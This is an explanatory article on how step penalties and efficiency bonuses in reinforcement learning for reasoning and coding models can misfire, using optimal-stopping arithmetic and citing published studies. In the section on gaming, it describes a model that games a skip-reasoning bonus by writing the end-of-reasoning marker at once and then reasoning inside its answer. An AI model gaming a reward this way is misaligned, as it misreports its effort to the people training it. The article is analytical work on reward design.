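# How efficiency bonuses in reinforcement learning go wrong: fixed step counts, per-step averages and ignored difficulty

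## What is an efficiency bonus, and what counts as its failure?

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring procedure scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An efficiency bonus is any part of the score that is higher when the system reaches the same result in fewer steps. A penalty on steps or length is the same thing with the sign reversed. Textbook problems about finding the shortest route to a goal have used such penalties for decades. Since about 2025, researchers have also applied them to language models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

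In *ReflexiCoder*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads a programming problem, reasons about it, drafts a program, reviews the draft in writing and then writes a revised program. It may review and revise several more times. A refinement step is one cycle of review and revision. The model's policy is the learned rule by which it chooses what to write next, including whether to start another review or stop. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from that policy, from the problem statement to the last revision.

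The reward is the number that a rollout earns. During training, Jiang and colleagues run every version of the program against tests, so a rollout with n refinement steps yields a series of quality scores, from r₀ for the draft and r₁ for the first revision up to rₙ. A score of 1 means that the program passes every test. After training, the model has no tests to consult and must decide from the text in front of it whether another review is worthwhile. Any skill it has at that decision comes from the rewards it earned during training, which are also the designer's only way to teach the policy how much effort to spend.

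A step can be a whole cycle of revision, but in other systems it is a call to a search engine, an action in a game, or a token (a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models generate text).

### Why designers add one

A reward for correctness alone does not penalize length, so the policy loses nothing by writing a tenth review that might catch a bug. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model with rewards only for correct final answers and proper formatting, and its responses grew steadily longer during training. Much of that growth was useful, since accuracy rose too.

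But longer outputs are more expensive and make users wait longer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the computation for attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, grows with the square of the length. Memory use also grows, and a server can handle fewer users at once. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes models that produce long, redundant reasoning even for trivial questions, which researchers call overthinking.

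Much of the reasoning that models write is wasted. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut finished stretches of reasoning at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each shortened version. They then looked for the earliest point at which accuracy reached its maximum. Across six models and four groups of benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. This is a high estimate, because it locates the best stopping point in hindsight, which no model can do while it is still writing. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 41–52% across five models, counting only the tokens written after the model first reaches its final answer. Guan and colleagues also found that the wasted share differed by about 20 percentage points,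 on average, between two attempts by the same model at the same question, so cutting all reasoning at a fixed fraction would not remove the waste cleanly.

The designer wants the policy to spend effort where it improves the result. For example, a program with a subtle bug should get a long review, and one that is already right should get none. An efficiency bonus instead measures the number of steps, so it is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the policy trains on in place of the real aim.

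### Five common forms

Let Q be 1 if the final program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and let n be the number of refinement steps. Suppose two rollouts on the same problem both start with a draft that passes 40% of the tests and end with a program that passes all of them. The short rollout takes one refinement step and the long one takes four. The short rollout also omits the written reasoning that normally comes before the draft, which matters only in the last row.

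| Form | Reward | Short rollout | Long rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per step | Q − c·n, with c = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Discount | γⁿ·Q, with γ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Average gain per step | Q + (rₙ − r₀)/n | 1.60 | 1.15 |
| Target length | Q, plus 0.5 if Q = 1 and n ≤ 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Skipped stage | 2·Q without the stage, Q with it | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A fixed penalty per step and a discount give nearly the same rewards for successful rollouts. When γ is close to 1, γⁿ is close to 1 − (1 − γ)·n, so a discount of 0.95 acts much like a step penalty of 0.05. Ayoub and colleagues, who multiply the reward for correctness by γ once for every reasoning token, treat a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting. That is a good approximation for successful rollouts, but not for failed ones. A discount leaves a failed rollout's reward at zero however long the rollout was, whereas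 a fixed penalty lowers the reward with every step. On a problem that the policy nearly always fails, the fixed penalty therefore favours giving up quickly, while the discount gives little incentive to do so. Some designers avoid this difference by applying the penalty only to correct rollouts.

The average-gain form divides the total improvement by the number of steps taken. Jiang and colleagues combine a close variant with a reward of 1/n for a program that passes all its tests and a penalty that starts only after five cycles. They added the average-gain term because they feared the rest of their reward might lead the model to "overfit to a fixed n, ignore task difficulty".

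Targets and caps vary in strictness. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits most of them into one expression, with a term for correctness, a term for length, and a switch that controls when the length term applies. Under a hard cap, training cuts off any response that exceeds the limit and scores it as wrong. The paper's own method, LASER, is gentler and has the shape shown in the table: a correct response within the target earns an extra 0.5, and a correct response beyond it keeps its ordinary reward. One version of a method called L1 subtracts an amount proportional to the distance from a requested length, so a response can lose reward for being too short as well as too long. The reward for the model Kimi k1.5 compares each response with the shortest and longest of several attempts at the same question, rather than with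 a fixed target. It adds 0.5 for the shortest correct response and subtracts 0.5 for the longest.

Rewarding a model for skipping a stage of work is the bluntest form of efficiency bonus, because it counts only whether the stage happened. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct answer 2 if the model skipped reasoning and 1 if it reasoned first; a wrong answer gets −1 without reasoning and 0 with it. *AdaptR1* (2026) applies the idea to systems that work in rounds. It adds a set amount for each round in which the model does no written reasoning, caps the total, and gives the bonus only if the answer is good enough. That last condition, a quality gate, appears in many designs. It stops a policy from collecting the bonus with quick wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether a slower attempt would have been right more often.

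### How GRPO turns rewards into training

A reinforcement learning algorithm uses rewards to adjust the model's weights. Many of the systems described above use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods commonly trained a second network to predict the reward on each task, then used that prediction to judge whether a rollout did better or worse than expected. GRPO drops the second network and instead samples a group of rollouts on the same task, using their average reward as the expectation.

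The arithmetic fits in a few lines. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at one programming problem under a fixed price of 0.05 per step:

| Rollout | Result | Steps | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes | 1 | 0.95 | +1.14 |
| B | passes | 4 | 0.80 | +0.84 |
| C | fails | 1 | −0.05 | −0.84 |
| D | fails | 4 | −0.20 | −1.14 |

The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is about 0.506. The last column shows each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The advantage sets how strongly training changes the policy and in which direction. Here the policy becomes more likely to write what it wrote in A and B, and less likely to write what it wrote in C and D. Because of the step penalty, the effect is stronger for A than for B and stronger for D than for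 C, but correctness still determines whether the advantage is positive or negative.

Two features of the procedure matter for efficiency bonuses. First, in the basic version, which scores only the finished output, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the second review in rollout D correctly identified a bug and a later revision broke the program again, training discourages both the good review and the bad revision. Second, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with others to the same prompt. A reward of 0.80 gets a positive advantage in the group above, but would get a negative one in a group where every other rollout earned 0.95. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group gives the policy no direction.

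Group sizes are usually larger than four. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 rollouts per question and *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Both limit how far a single update can move the policy, and penalise the policy for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

### Three kinds of failure

The general worry about proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, quote the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They give the example of a school exam, where scores track knowledge reasonably well until students have strong enough reasons to raise them by other means, such as cheating. In reinforcement learning, they expect training on an imperfect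 proxy to improve the real objective at first and then, past some point, to harm it.

Step counts fit this pattern. The first steps an agent cuts may well be repeated checks of a program that already works, which is what the designer wants. After that, it can only save more steps by cutting reviews that find bugs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Both count as Goodhart failures. An efficiency bonus can cause them in three ways, which need different fixes.

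One kind of failure is mis-specification, where the policy that earns the most reward is not the policy the designer wants. This can happen even when training works correctly and the steps are counted accurately. For example, suppose the reward sets a hard cap of two refinement steps and a problem takes three to solve. The correct third revision then earns the same reward as a wrong answer, so even an ideal learner would never write it. Fixing this requires changing the reward formula or the numbers in it.

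Gaming occurs when the policy keeps the number of counted steps low but continues the effort elsewhere. Gan and colleagues describe the standard case for skipped stages, in which the model immediately writes the marker that ends its reasoning, so the response is classified as having none, and then reasons at length in the space meant for the answer. It gets the higher reward but saves little effort. Gaming differs from mis-specification in practice because the formula might be fine if n really measured effort, so the measurement is what needs fixing. On a strict definition, gaming could also count as mis-specification, since a reward that a policy can cheat is in some sense the wrong reward.

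In the remaining case, the reward is sound but the training algorithm distorts it. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies and a discount close enough to 1, the policy with the highest reward is the most accurate one available and, among equally accurate ones, the shortest. But they warn that a policy that changes too fast under the discount can collapse, learning to stop early and losing its ability to reason. To slow it down, they penalize it for diverging from a recent copy of itself. GRPO can also distort the reward, because dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in length when a group's rewards are otherwise alike. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division to reduce bias.

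These failures can occur together, and one can contribute to another. A cap that is too tight for hard problems is mis-specified, and it also increases the incentive to move work to where it isn't counted. GRPO may then amplify whichever trick separates the highest-scoring rollouts in a group from the rest.

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal the cause either. A trained code model might take exactly one refinement step on every problem for several reasons. Its reward formula may give the highest reward for stopping there. The model may have learned to do three revisions' worth of work in one counted step, or training may have eliminated second steps before the model learned to use them well. Or nothing may have gone wrong, because a second step would never have improved the program. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring how much the missing steps would have improved the results.

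## When is another step worth taking, and what should it cost?

Skipping a step is a loss only if the step would have improved the result by more than the reward given up to take it. The expected improvement from one more step is its marginal gain, and the reward that a policy gives up to take it is the step penalty. Weighing the two is a problem in optimal stopping, a branch of mathematics with roots in the statistician Abraham Wald's work of the 1940s. In such problems, the decision-maker at each stage can accept the current outcome or take a penalty to see the next one.

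### The stopping rule

Take a program under revision. Let x stand for its current state, g(x) for the payoff from stopping and submitting it, and c for the step price. One more step turns x into a new state x′. Nobody can predict x′ exactly, so E denotes an average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. If V(x) is the most that any policy can expect to earn from x onwards, then

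V(x) = max{ g(x), −c + E V(x′) }

This is a Bellman equation. The first term is the value of stopping now. The second is the expected value of taking another step and acting optimally afterwards, minus the step's cost c. The best policy continues whenever the second term is larger, which means E V(x′) − g(x) > c.

A simpler test is often enough. If the policy would stop after the next step regardless of the result, V(x′) equals g(x′), and the policy should continue only while the expected gain from one more step exceeds the step penalty, E g(x′) − g(x) > c. This test is exact when the work never gets worse and the gains shrink as it improves, because then a step that gains less than the penalty can't lead to a later step that gains more. Otherwise the test can stop the policy too early. Suppose a model has to reorganise a program before it can fix a bug. The reorganisation adds nothing to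 the test score and the fix adds 0.3. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, the two steps together give a net gain of 0.20, but a policy that considers only the next step would stop because the reorganisation alone gains nothing.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out this reasoning for programs that must decide how long to compute before acting. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they applied it to choosing moves in board games. They showed that the one-step shortcut is "untenable in general", but their Othello program still soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way.

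*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and continuing optimally afterwards, minus the cost of the whole sequence. Stopping has a value of zero, so the program stops when no computation has a positive value. This is the Bellman condition with all terms moved to one side. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (2013) uses nearly the same quantity for programs that prove theorems, citing definitions from 1988 and 1990. Its net version also subtracts the cost of acting later. The cost of a step can therefore include a user's waiting time as well as the money spent on computing.

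The simplest efficiency bonus, a reward of Q − c·n, favours exactly this stopping rule if c matches the real cost of a step. A reward for average gain per step has a different optimum.

### Three tasks at one price

Suppose each step closes 40% of the gap between the current quality and a perfect score of 1, and costs 0.05. A step then pays for itself if 0.4 times the gap is more than 0.05, so the policy should continue until the quality reaches 0.875. Three tasks start at different distances from that line:

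| Starting quality | Gain from each successive step | Steps taken | Final quality | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.7 | 0.120, 0.072, 0.043 | 2 | 0.892 | 0.792 |
| 0.2 | 0.320, 0.192, 0.115, 0.069, 0.041 | 4 | 0.896 | 0.696 |

The last gain in each row is the first one below 0.05, so the policy skips that step. The policy's mean net value over the three tasks is about 0.796.

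A policy that takes the same number of steps on every task does worse. Its mean net value is 0.600 with no steps, 0.710 with one, 0.756 with two, 0.764 with three and 0.748 with four. Even with three steps, the best fixed number, it wastes all three on the first task and stops one step early on the last. The adaptive policy averages two steps per task and reaches a mean quality of 0.896, compared with 0.856 for a policy that takes two steps on every task.

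The adaptive policy beats the best fixed step count by only about 0.033, even though the tasks differ a great deal. This advantage would disappear if all three tasks started at the same quality, since the best policy would then take the same number of steps on each. The adaptive policy also gains this advantage only if it can distinguish the tasks. A policy that cannot estimate the quality of its own draft can do no better than taking three steps on every task.

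A discount of 0.95 per step also leads to zero, two and four steps here. But the penalty for each step is a percentage of the expected reward. A step reduces an expected reward of 0.9 by about 0.045, and one of 0.2 by about 0.01.

### Coding models that stop at a threshold

Real models do not close a fixed share of the gap at every step. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) had three commercial language models (Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1) write programs for 50 tasks and then refine each program ten times. After every refinement, a test suite ran the code and scored it from 0 to 1. Code that failed the tests scored 0, and working code scored higher the less time and memory it used.

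All three models improved their programs, mostly in the first three or four refinements. The total cost kept rising at a roughly constant rate, averaging 1 cent per refinement for Haiku, half a cent for Codex Mini and a quarter of a cent for Flash-Lite.

Hammar and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these data, predicting the next score from the current one. They found that a better program tends to lead to a better next program, and that the expected gain shrinks as the score rises. If both patterns hold exactly, the best policy is to stop as soon as the score reaches a certain threshold. The threshold stays the same even when few of the ten refinements remain, because the procedure always keeps the best program so far. A score that has reached the threshold can't drop back below it, so having more refinements left doesn't make it worth continuing.

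The stopping threshold depends on how much a good program is worth. The payoff in this study is the score multiplied by a weight β, so another refinement is worthwhile while the expected gain in score exceeds c/β, where c is the cost of a refinement. For Haiku at the lowest weight that Hammar and colleagues mention, 0.01, even raising the score from 0 to 1 would only just cover the cost of a refinement, so stopping at once is correct. At higher weights, the stopping threshold rises and the policy refines for longer. The cost of a step can come from an invoice, but somebody has to choose β, which determines how much refinement is worthwhile.

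They then tested the policy on 50 more tasks, using three models and four weights, against fixed counts of one to six refinements. In all twelve combinations, the threshold policy had a higher expected net payoff than even the best fixed count for that combination. The best fixed count rose with the weight. The threshold policy also beat an earlier adaptive method, which chooses among eleven candidate thresholds using running estimates of their value.

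This is good evidence that adapting the number of steps helps, though the conditions favor it considerably. The policy always has a score for the current program from an external test suite. It also keeps the best program so far, so a refinement that breaks the code wastes only that attempt. Many trained models have neither advantage. After training, the ReflexiCoder model of Jiang and colleagues has to judge its programs without running them.

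The score also doesn't reflect the number of failed attempts. A program that has failed its tests six times in a row scores 0, the same as one that has failed once, so with any threshold above zero, the policy keeps refining both, up to the limit of ten. Repeated failure suggests that the next attempt is less likely to work, and a policy could take this into account if x included the history of attempts as well as the latest score.

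### What happens at the wrong price

A policy can follow the stopping rule perfectly and still waste effort if the designer has set the wrong price. In the three-task example, suppose a step really costs 0.05 but the reward charges something else. The last column counts steps at their real cost:

| Price in the reward | Steps on the three tasks | Mean net value at the real cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2, 4, 6 | 0.763 |
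| 0.05 | 0, 2, 4 | 0.796 |
| 0.15 | 0, 0, 2 | 0.737 |
| 0.35 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.600 |

When the penalty per step is three times the real cost, the policy still adapts to the task but does worse than always taking three steps. When the penalty is above 0.32, which is the gain from the first step on the hardest task, the policy takes no steps.

Many tasks give no partial credit. On these tasks, the penalty per step, c, determines how likely a step must be to succeed before it is worth taking. Suppose a wrong answer earns 0, a correct one earns 1, and the current answer is wrong. If each step has a probability p of correcting it, another step is worth taking when p is greater than c. The same condition holds if the policy can keep trying with the same p, because success then takes 1/p steps on average, for an average total penalty of c/p. With a penalty of 0.05, the policy therefore abandons any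 problem on which a step has less than a 5% chance of success. Raising the penalty to 0.3 raises that threshold to 30%. If the designer also subtracts 1 for a wrong final answer, correcting the answer raises the reward by 2 instead of 1, so the threshold falls by half.

Giving up below the break-even chance of success is sensible when the penalty per step reflects the resources a step really uses. If those resources are worth 0.3 of the reward for success, a 20% chance of success doesn't justify taking the step. But a designer who picks the penalty for another reason, such as making average length fall quickly in training, sets a break-even chance without meaning to.

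A standard textbook example follows this effect to its end. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent on a grid of four columns and three rows, with one square blocked. Two squares are exits, one worth +1 and the other, directly below it, worth −1. The agent's moves are unreliable. Each goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to one side or the other with probability 0.1 each. Every step in a non-exit square also adds a fixed reward, normally negative, and the best policy depends on its size:

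| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| −1.6284 or lower | Head for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1, at the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round where the shortcut passes the −1 exit |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Take no risks, even if this means walking into a wall again and again |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

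There are six more policies for the values in between. In every row, the good exit is worth 2 more than the bad one. From the square beside the bad exit, the good exit is one move further away. If the penalty per step is large enough, that extra move and the chance of slipping on the way outweigh the difference between the exits. For a model that revises programs, leaving by the nearest exit means submitting whatever it has. Problems in the range from −0.4278 to −0.0850 may be harder to notice in practice, because the agent still heads for the good exit and usually gets there, but it accepts risks that it would have avoided with a smaller penalty.

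Published rewards contain errors of this size. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined rewards that researchers had used to train simulated self-driving cars. For nine of them, the paper could compare the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Seven gave the crash the higher total. Each of these rewards adds up several terms, so a time penalty is not the only possible cause, but in all seven, the reward the car loses by not driving outweighs the penalty for a collision.

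The other two rewards passed that test but failed a finer one. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked earned more reward on average than driving, which is again a break-even chance. If a completed trip is worth 1, staying parked 0 and a crash −1, the car should set off whenever it is more likely than not to arrive. To require 999 safe arrivals for every crash, the designer would have to set the crash at −999. Under all nine rewards, driving still earned more than staying parked for a car that crashed as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the most cautious reward, the car could crash 4,666 times as often as that driver before staying parked became the better choice. Real-world safety is the wrong standard for one of the nine, which came from a racing video game, but it applies to the other eight.

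All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. A designer who tunes a step penalty this way learns which number gives tolerable results with one algorithm and one length of training, but may never do the line of arithmetic that gives the break-even chance it implies. Knox and colleagues also propose expressing driving rewards in money, which would force a designer to say what a minute or a collision is worth. Hammar and colleagues do much the same for programs when they set β against a price in dollars.

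### Stopping without an outside score

Deciding whether to take another step is harder for a model that has to judge its own work, because it isn't told whether its current answer is already right. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with BAGEL, a model that can both generate and inspect images. Given a request such as "a clock below a tv", the model draws a picture, inspects it and writes a comment on what is wrong. It then either edits the picture or marks it as done, with at most three edits allowed. A separate program, the verifier, checks the pictures during training, but its results are never shown to the model.

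Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned this routine by imitating examples and made an average of 1.65 edits per picture. When Fan and colleagues forced it to make all three, the share of wrong pictures it repaired rose from 20.6% to 28.8%, but the share of correct pictures it spoiled rose from 6.5% to 9.7%, and accuracy stayed at 72%. Stopping early was therefore not a mistake for that model. After reinforcement learning, three edits per picture raised accuracy from 73% to 84%. The marginal gain from a step therefore depends on the policy taking it as well as on the task.

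The reward in that training run included no penalty for making an edit. It increased with the quality of the final picture and with improvements along the way, and it dropped by 0.5 if the model declared a wrong picture done. Spreading an improvement over several edits also increased the reward. For example, raising a picture's score from 0.4 to 1.0 in two equal edits gave a reward 0.09 higher than doing it in one.

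Whether the model should declare a picture done or edit it again depends on how confident it is that the picture is right. Suppose that stopping, compared with editing again, gains G if the picture is right and loses L if it is wrong. The two choices are equally good when the confidence equals L/(L + G). Under the original reward, counting only the terms attached to the stopping decision, L is 0.5 and G is zero. The threshold is then 1.0, so the model should stop only when it is certain.

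Fan and colleagues also trained a version that received a bonus for declaring a correct picture done and a penalty of 0.5 for editing a picture that was already correct. They calculated that these changes lowered the break-even confidence for stopping to 0.5. Both versions started from the same model and trained on the same prompts for 500 updates. Final accuracy was 82% with the original reward and 79% with the new one. The new version got 116 pictures wrong, 112 of which it had declared done.

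The 112 premature stops show the mechanism clearly, but they overstate the damage. With the original reward, the model used all its edits and still failed on about 18% of the prompts, so many of the 112 pictures would probably have stayed wrong anyway. The difference in accuracy is three points, from one training run with each reward, and because the bonus and the penalty were introduced together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also ignores the resources each edit uses. If each edit used a lot of them, losing three points might be a fair exchange for the edits saved. But Fan and colleagues chose to measure accuracy within three edits, and by that standard the new reward made the model stop too readily.

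The original reward led to the other extreme. It justified stopping only when the model was certain, which would practically never happen, and the model made all three edits on every picture. By the end of full training, it was spoiling 8.8% of the pictures that had been correct from the start. In one case, it drew four giraffes as requested, miscounted them as three, and added another. Removing the extra reward for improvement over several edits did not change the number of edits. This fits the break-even account, because even without that extra reward the model gained nothing by stopping.

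Better judgement would reduce both kinds of error, but it is hard to get. When Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 inspect the untrained model's pictures instead, it accepted 67 of 163 wrong ones without requesting any edits. BAGEL's internal activations contain some usable information about whether a picture is correct. A simple classifier that reads them ranked a correct picture above a wrong one about 80% of the time, both before and after reinforcement learning. If stopping never increases the reward, the model has no incentive to use that information to decide when to stop.

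A step penalty that is right for the finished model can be too high while the model is still learning. During training, the share of edits that produced a successful repair rose from 11% to 38%. Suppose the right penalty for an edit was a fifth of the value of a correct picture. At the start of training, the average edit would not have been worth making, and a policy given the full penalty could have learned to stop editing before it became good at it. By the end, edits on wrong pictures would have been well worth making. Knox and colleagues describe the same problem with collision penalties, which can teach a poor driver never to leave the parking space. They suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A designer could introduce a step penalty in the same way, keeping it low until the policy has learned to use steps well.

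## Why does paying for average gain per step favour stopping at the first?

A reward that divides the total improvement by the number of steps can favour stopping after the first step, even though it seems to reward effort that works. The easiest improvements often come first, and if each step gains no more than the one before, no run has a higher average than the shortest. Jiang and colleagues hoped that a term of this kind would keep ReflexiCoder from settling on a fixed number of revisions, but on its own it favours one revision on every task where the gains follow this pattern.

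The proof is short. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the gains from successive steps, and let Aₙ be the average of the first n. One more step changes the average by

Aₙ₊₁ − Aₙ = (dₙ₊₁ − Aₙ)/(n + 1)

so the average rises only if the new gain is larger than the average so far. Suppose that no step gains more than the one before it. Then dₙ₊₁ is no larger than any of the n gains that make up Aₙ, so it can't be larger than their average, and the average never rises. The shortest run that the rules permit is always optimal. Longer runs can tie with it if the gains are equal, but they can't beat it.

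Difficulty plays no part in this. If every gain on a task doubles, every average doubles too, and the first step still has the highest one. In the three-task example, where each step closes 40% of the gap to a perfect score, the averages fall on every task:

| Starting quality | Average after 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Steps worth taking at a price of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0 |
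| 0.7 | 0.120 | 0.096 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.256 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 4 |

A policy that maximises average gain per step takes one step on each task. With no steps the average is 0/0, so the designer has to choose a value. If that value is zero, any gain makes one step better than none. The policy's mean net value is 0.71, compared with 0.796 for the best policy. It wastes a step on the first task and stops at a quality of 0.52 on the last, where three more steps would each have increased the net value.

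Designers usually add the average to a reward for final quality, which favours taking more steps. With equal weights, the best number of steps in this example rises from one to six on all three tasks. Both terms are proportional to the task's starting gap, so changing the weights would change the best number of steps but would not make it depend on difficulty in this example. Taking six steps on every task gives a mean net value of 0.681, which is worse than taking one step on every task.

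### When the average can rise

The average rises when early steps gain little and a later one gains a lot. The model that has to reorganise a program before it can fix a bug gains 0 and then 0.3, so its average rises from 0 to 0.15. If a third step would gain another 0.1, the average would drop to 0.133, so the policy does best to stop at the fix, even though a gain of 0.1 is twice the penalty of 0.05 per step.

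Tasks without partial credit are an extreme case. Every failed step gains nothing, so when a policy detects that it has failed, stopping earns zero and another attempt might earn more. The average-gain term therefore never favours giving up on such a task, even if the chance of success is one in a thousand.

Luck can also make a longer run worthwhile, because the proof holds only if gains decrease from step to step within each run, not just on average across runs. Suppose every step has an even chance of gaining 0.2 or nothing. Any fixed number of steps then has an expected average gain of 0.1 per step. But a policy that stops if the first step succeeds, and otherwise takes one more, has an expected average of 0.125. It scores higher because it stops after a lucky step, whether or not the work is finished.

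The other exception is a fixed overhead. Each task may take some time T before the first step, for instance to load the files and read the problem. If the designer counts that time, the reward becomes the total gain divided by T + n, which reduces the reward most when the model stops early. With an overhead equal to five steps, the best number of steps in the three-task example rises from one to three, but it is still the same for every task because the size of the gap cancels out.

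### The marginal value theorem

Ecologists study a similar ratio in animals that feed in patches. A bird in a berry bush eats quickly at first and more slowly as the berries run out, and it eats nothing while it flies to the next bush. The marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, gives the best time to leave. To eat as much as possible per hour in the long run, the bird should stay until its current rate of intake falls to its average rate over the whole habitat, including travel time.

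Under the theorem, a policy should take another step as long as the marginal gain exceeds ρ, the long-run average gain per unit of time. This is the stopping rule from the previous section with ρ as the step price, except that ρ depends on what the policy could earn on other tasks rather than on the cost of electricity.

Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, lists two consequences: the rate of gain at the moment of leaving should be the same in every type of patch, and longer journeys should lead to longer stays. If the journey takes no time, the bird should move on almost at once, because a fresh bush always offers quicker eating. Average gain per step is a foraging rate with the travel time left out. *Maximizing the Rate of Return*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, gives a similar result for a warehouse, whose owner should restock every day if restocking is free. In its numerical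 example, a ten-item warehouse should run empty before the owner restocks if restocking costs more than the profit on six items.

With an overhead of five steps per task and equal numbers of each task, the theorem gives zero, three and four steps for the three tasks. The long-run gain is 0.0423 per unit of time, compared with 0.0392 for three steps on every task. Using a single ρ for all tasks makes the number of steps depend on difficulty, which using a separate ratio for each task did not.

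Real animals follow the theorem only loosely. They generally stay longer when journeys are longer, and Stephens knew of just two exceptions. But in 125 studies of this and a related model of prey choice, he and a co-author had found only 11 unambiguous matches to the predicted quantities, although most of the studies were not designed to test those predictions.

### The mean of ratios and the ratio of totals

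A designer who wants a high long-run rate might reward each rollout's gain divided by its own time, including overhead. This maximises the mean of the per-task ratios, which is not the same as the total gain divided by the total time.

Suppose the overhead is T = 5 and the stream contains equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. An easy task yields a gain of 0.8 after one step. A hard task yields a total gain of 0.2 after one step or 0.4 after four steps.

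| Steps on the hard task | Gain on it | Time, with overhead | Its own ratio | Total gain over total time, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.033 | 1.0/12 = 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 9 | 0.044 | 1.2/15 = 0.080 |

Taking four steps instead of one improves the hard task's own ratio but lowers the long-run rate, because the three extra steps gain 0.067 each. That is good for a hard task but less than the policy gains per step on average by moving on to the next task.

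If a policy repeats its behaviour over many independent tasks, the law of large numbers makes its total gain per unit of time approach the expected gain divided by the expected time. For that reason, *Maximizing the Rate of Return* chooses this ratio as the goal, rather than the expected value of each task's ratio. (The same distinction matters in the training loss, where some algorithms average over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses.)

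The opposite error is also possible. *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) describes a simulated decision problem in which one situation offers a choice between a reward of 1.0 in one unit of time and 1.8 in two. The quick option has the higher ratio of reward to time, 1.0 against 0.9. But the slow one earns an extra 0.8 for one extra unit of time, so it is the better choice whenever the long-run rate is below 0.8, as it was in all the paper's simulations. Per-task ratios can therefore lead a policy to spend too long on poor tasks and too little time on rich ones.

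### Charging for time at the going rate

The long-run rate depends on every task in the stream, so a designer can't calculate it from one rollout. The usual solution is to replace the ratio with a subtraction. Let r be the reward from an action, δ the time it takes and ρ a guess at the best achievable rate. The method finds the policy with the highest average value of r − ρδ, measures its rate, and uses that rate as the next guess for ρ.

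If the guess ρ is too low, some policy earns more reward on average than the ρδ subtracted for its time, so the best average of r − ρδ is positive. If the guess is too high, every policy earns less than is subtracted, and the best average is negative. The best average is zero only when ρ equals the best achievable rate. *Maximizing the Rate of Return* calls this rate the "shadow" cost of time, because the best policy behaves as if each unit of time reduced its reward by that amount.

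In the example with easy and hard tasks, the search starts at ρ = 0. Time then carries no penalty, so the best choice on the hard task is four steps, which gives a rate of 0.080. With ρ set to 0.080, the hard task's value is 0.2 − 0.48 = −0.28 with one step and 0.4 − 0.72 = −0.32 with four. One step is now better, and switching to it raises the rate to 0.083. Another round changes nothing, so the search ends. The hard task's value is still negative, but the policy can't avoid the overhead here, and taking no steps would give an even lower value.

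Dinkelbach (1967) published the general algorithm in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*. Schaible (1976) showed in *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm* that it converges superlinearly, meaning the error shrinks by a larger and larger factor as the rounds go on. But each round requires the best policy for the current per-step penalty, and for a language model, finding that policy is the hard part.

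### Reward-rate Policy Gradient

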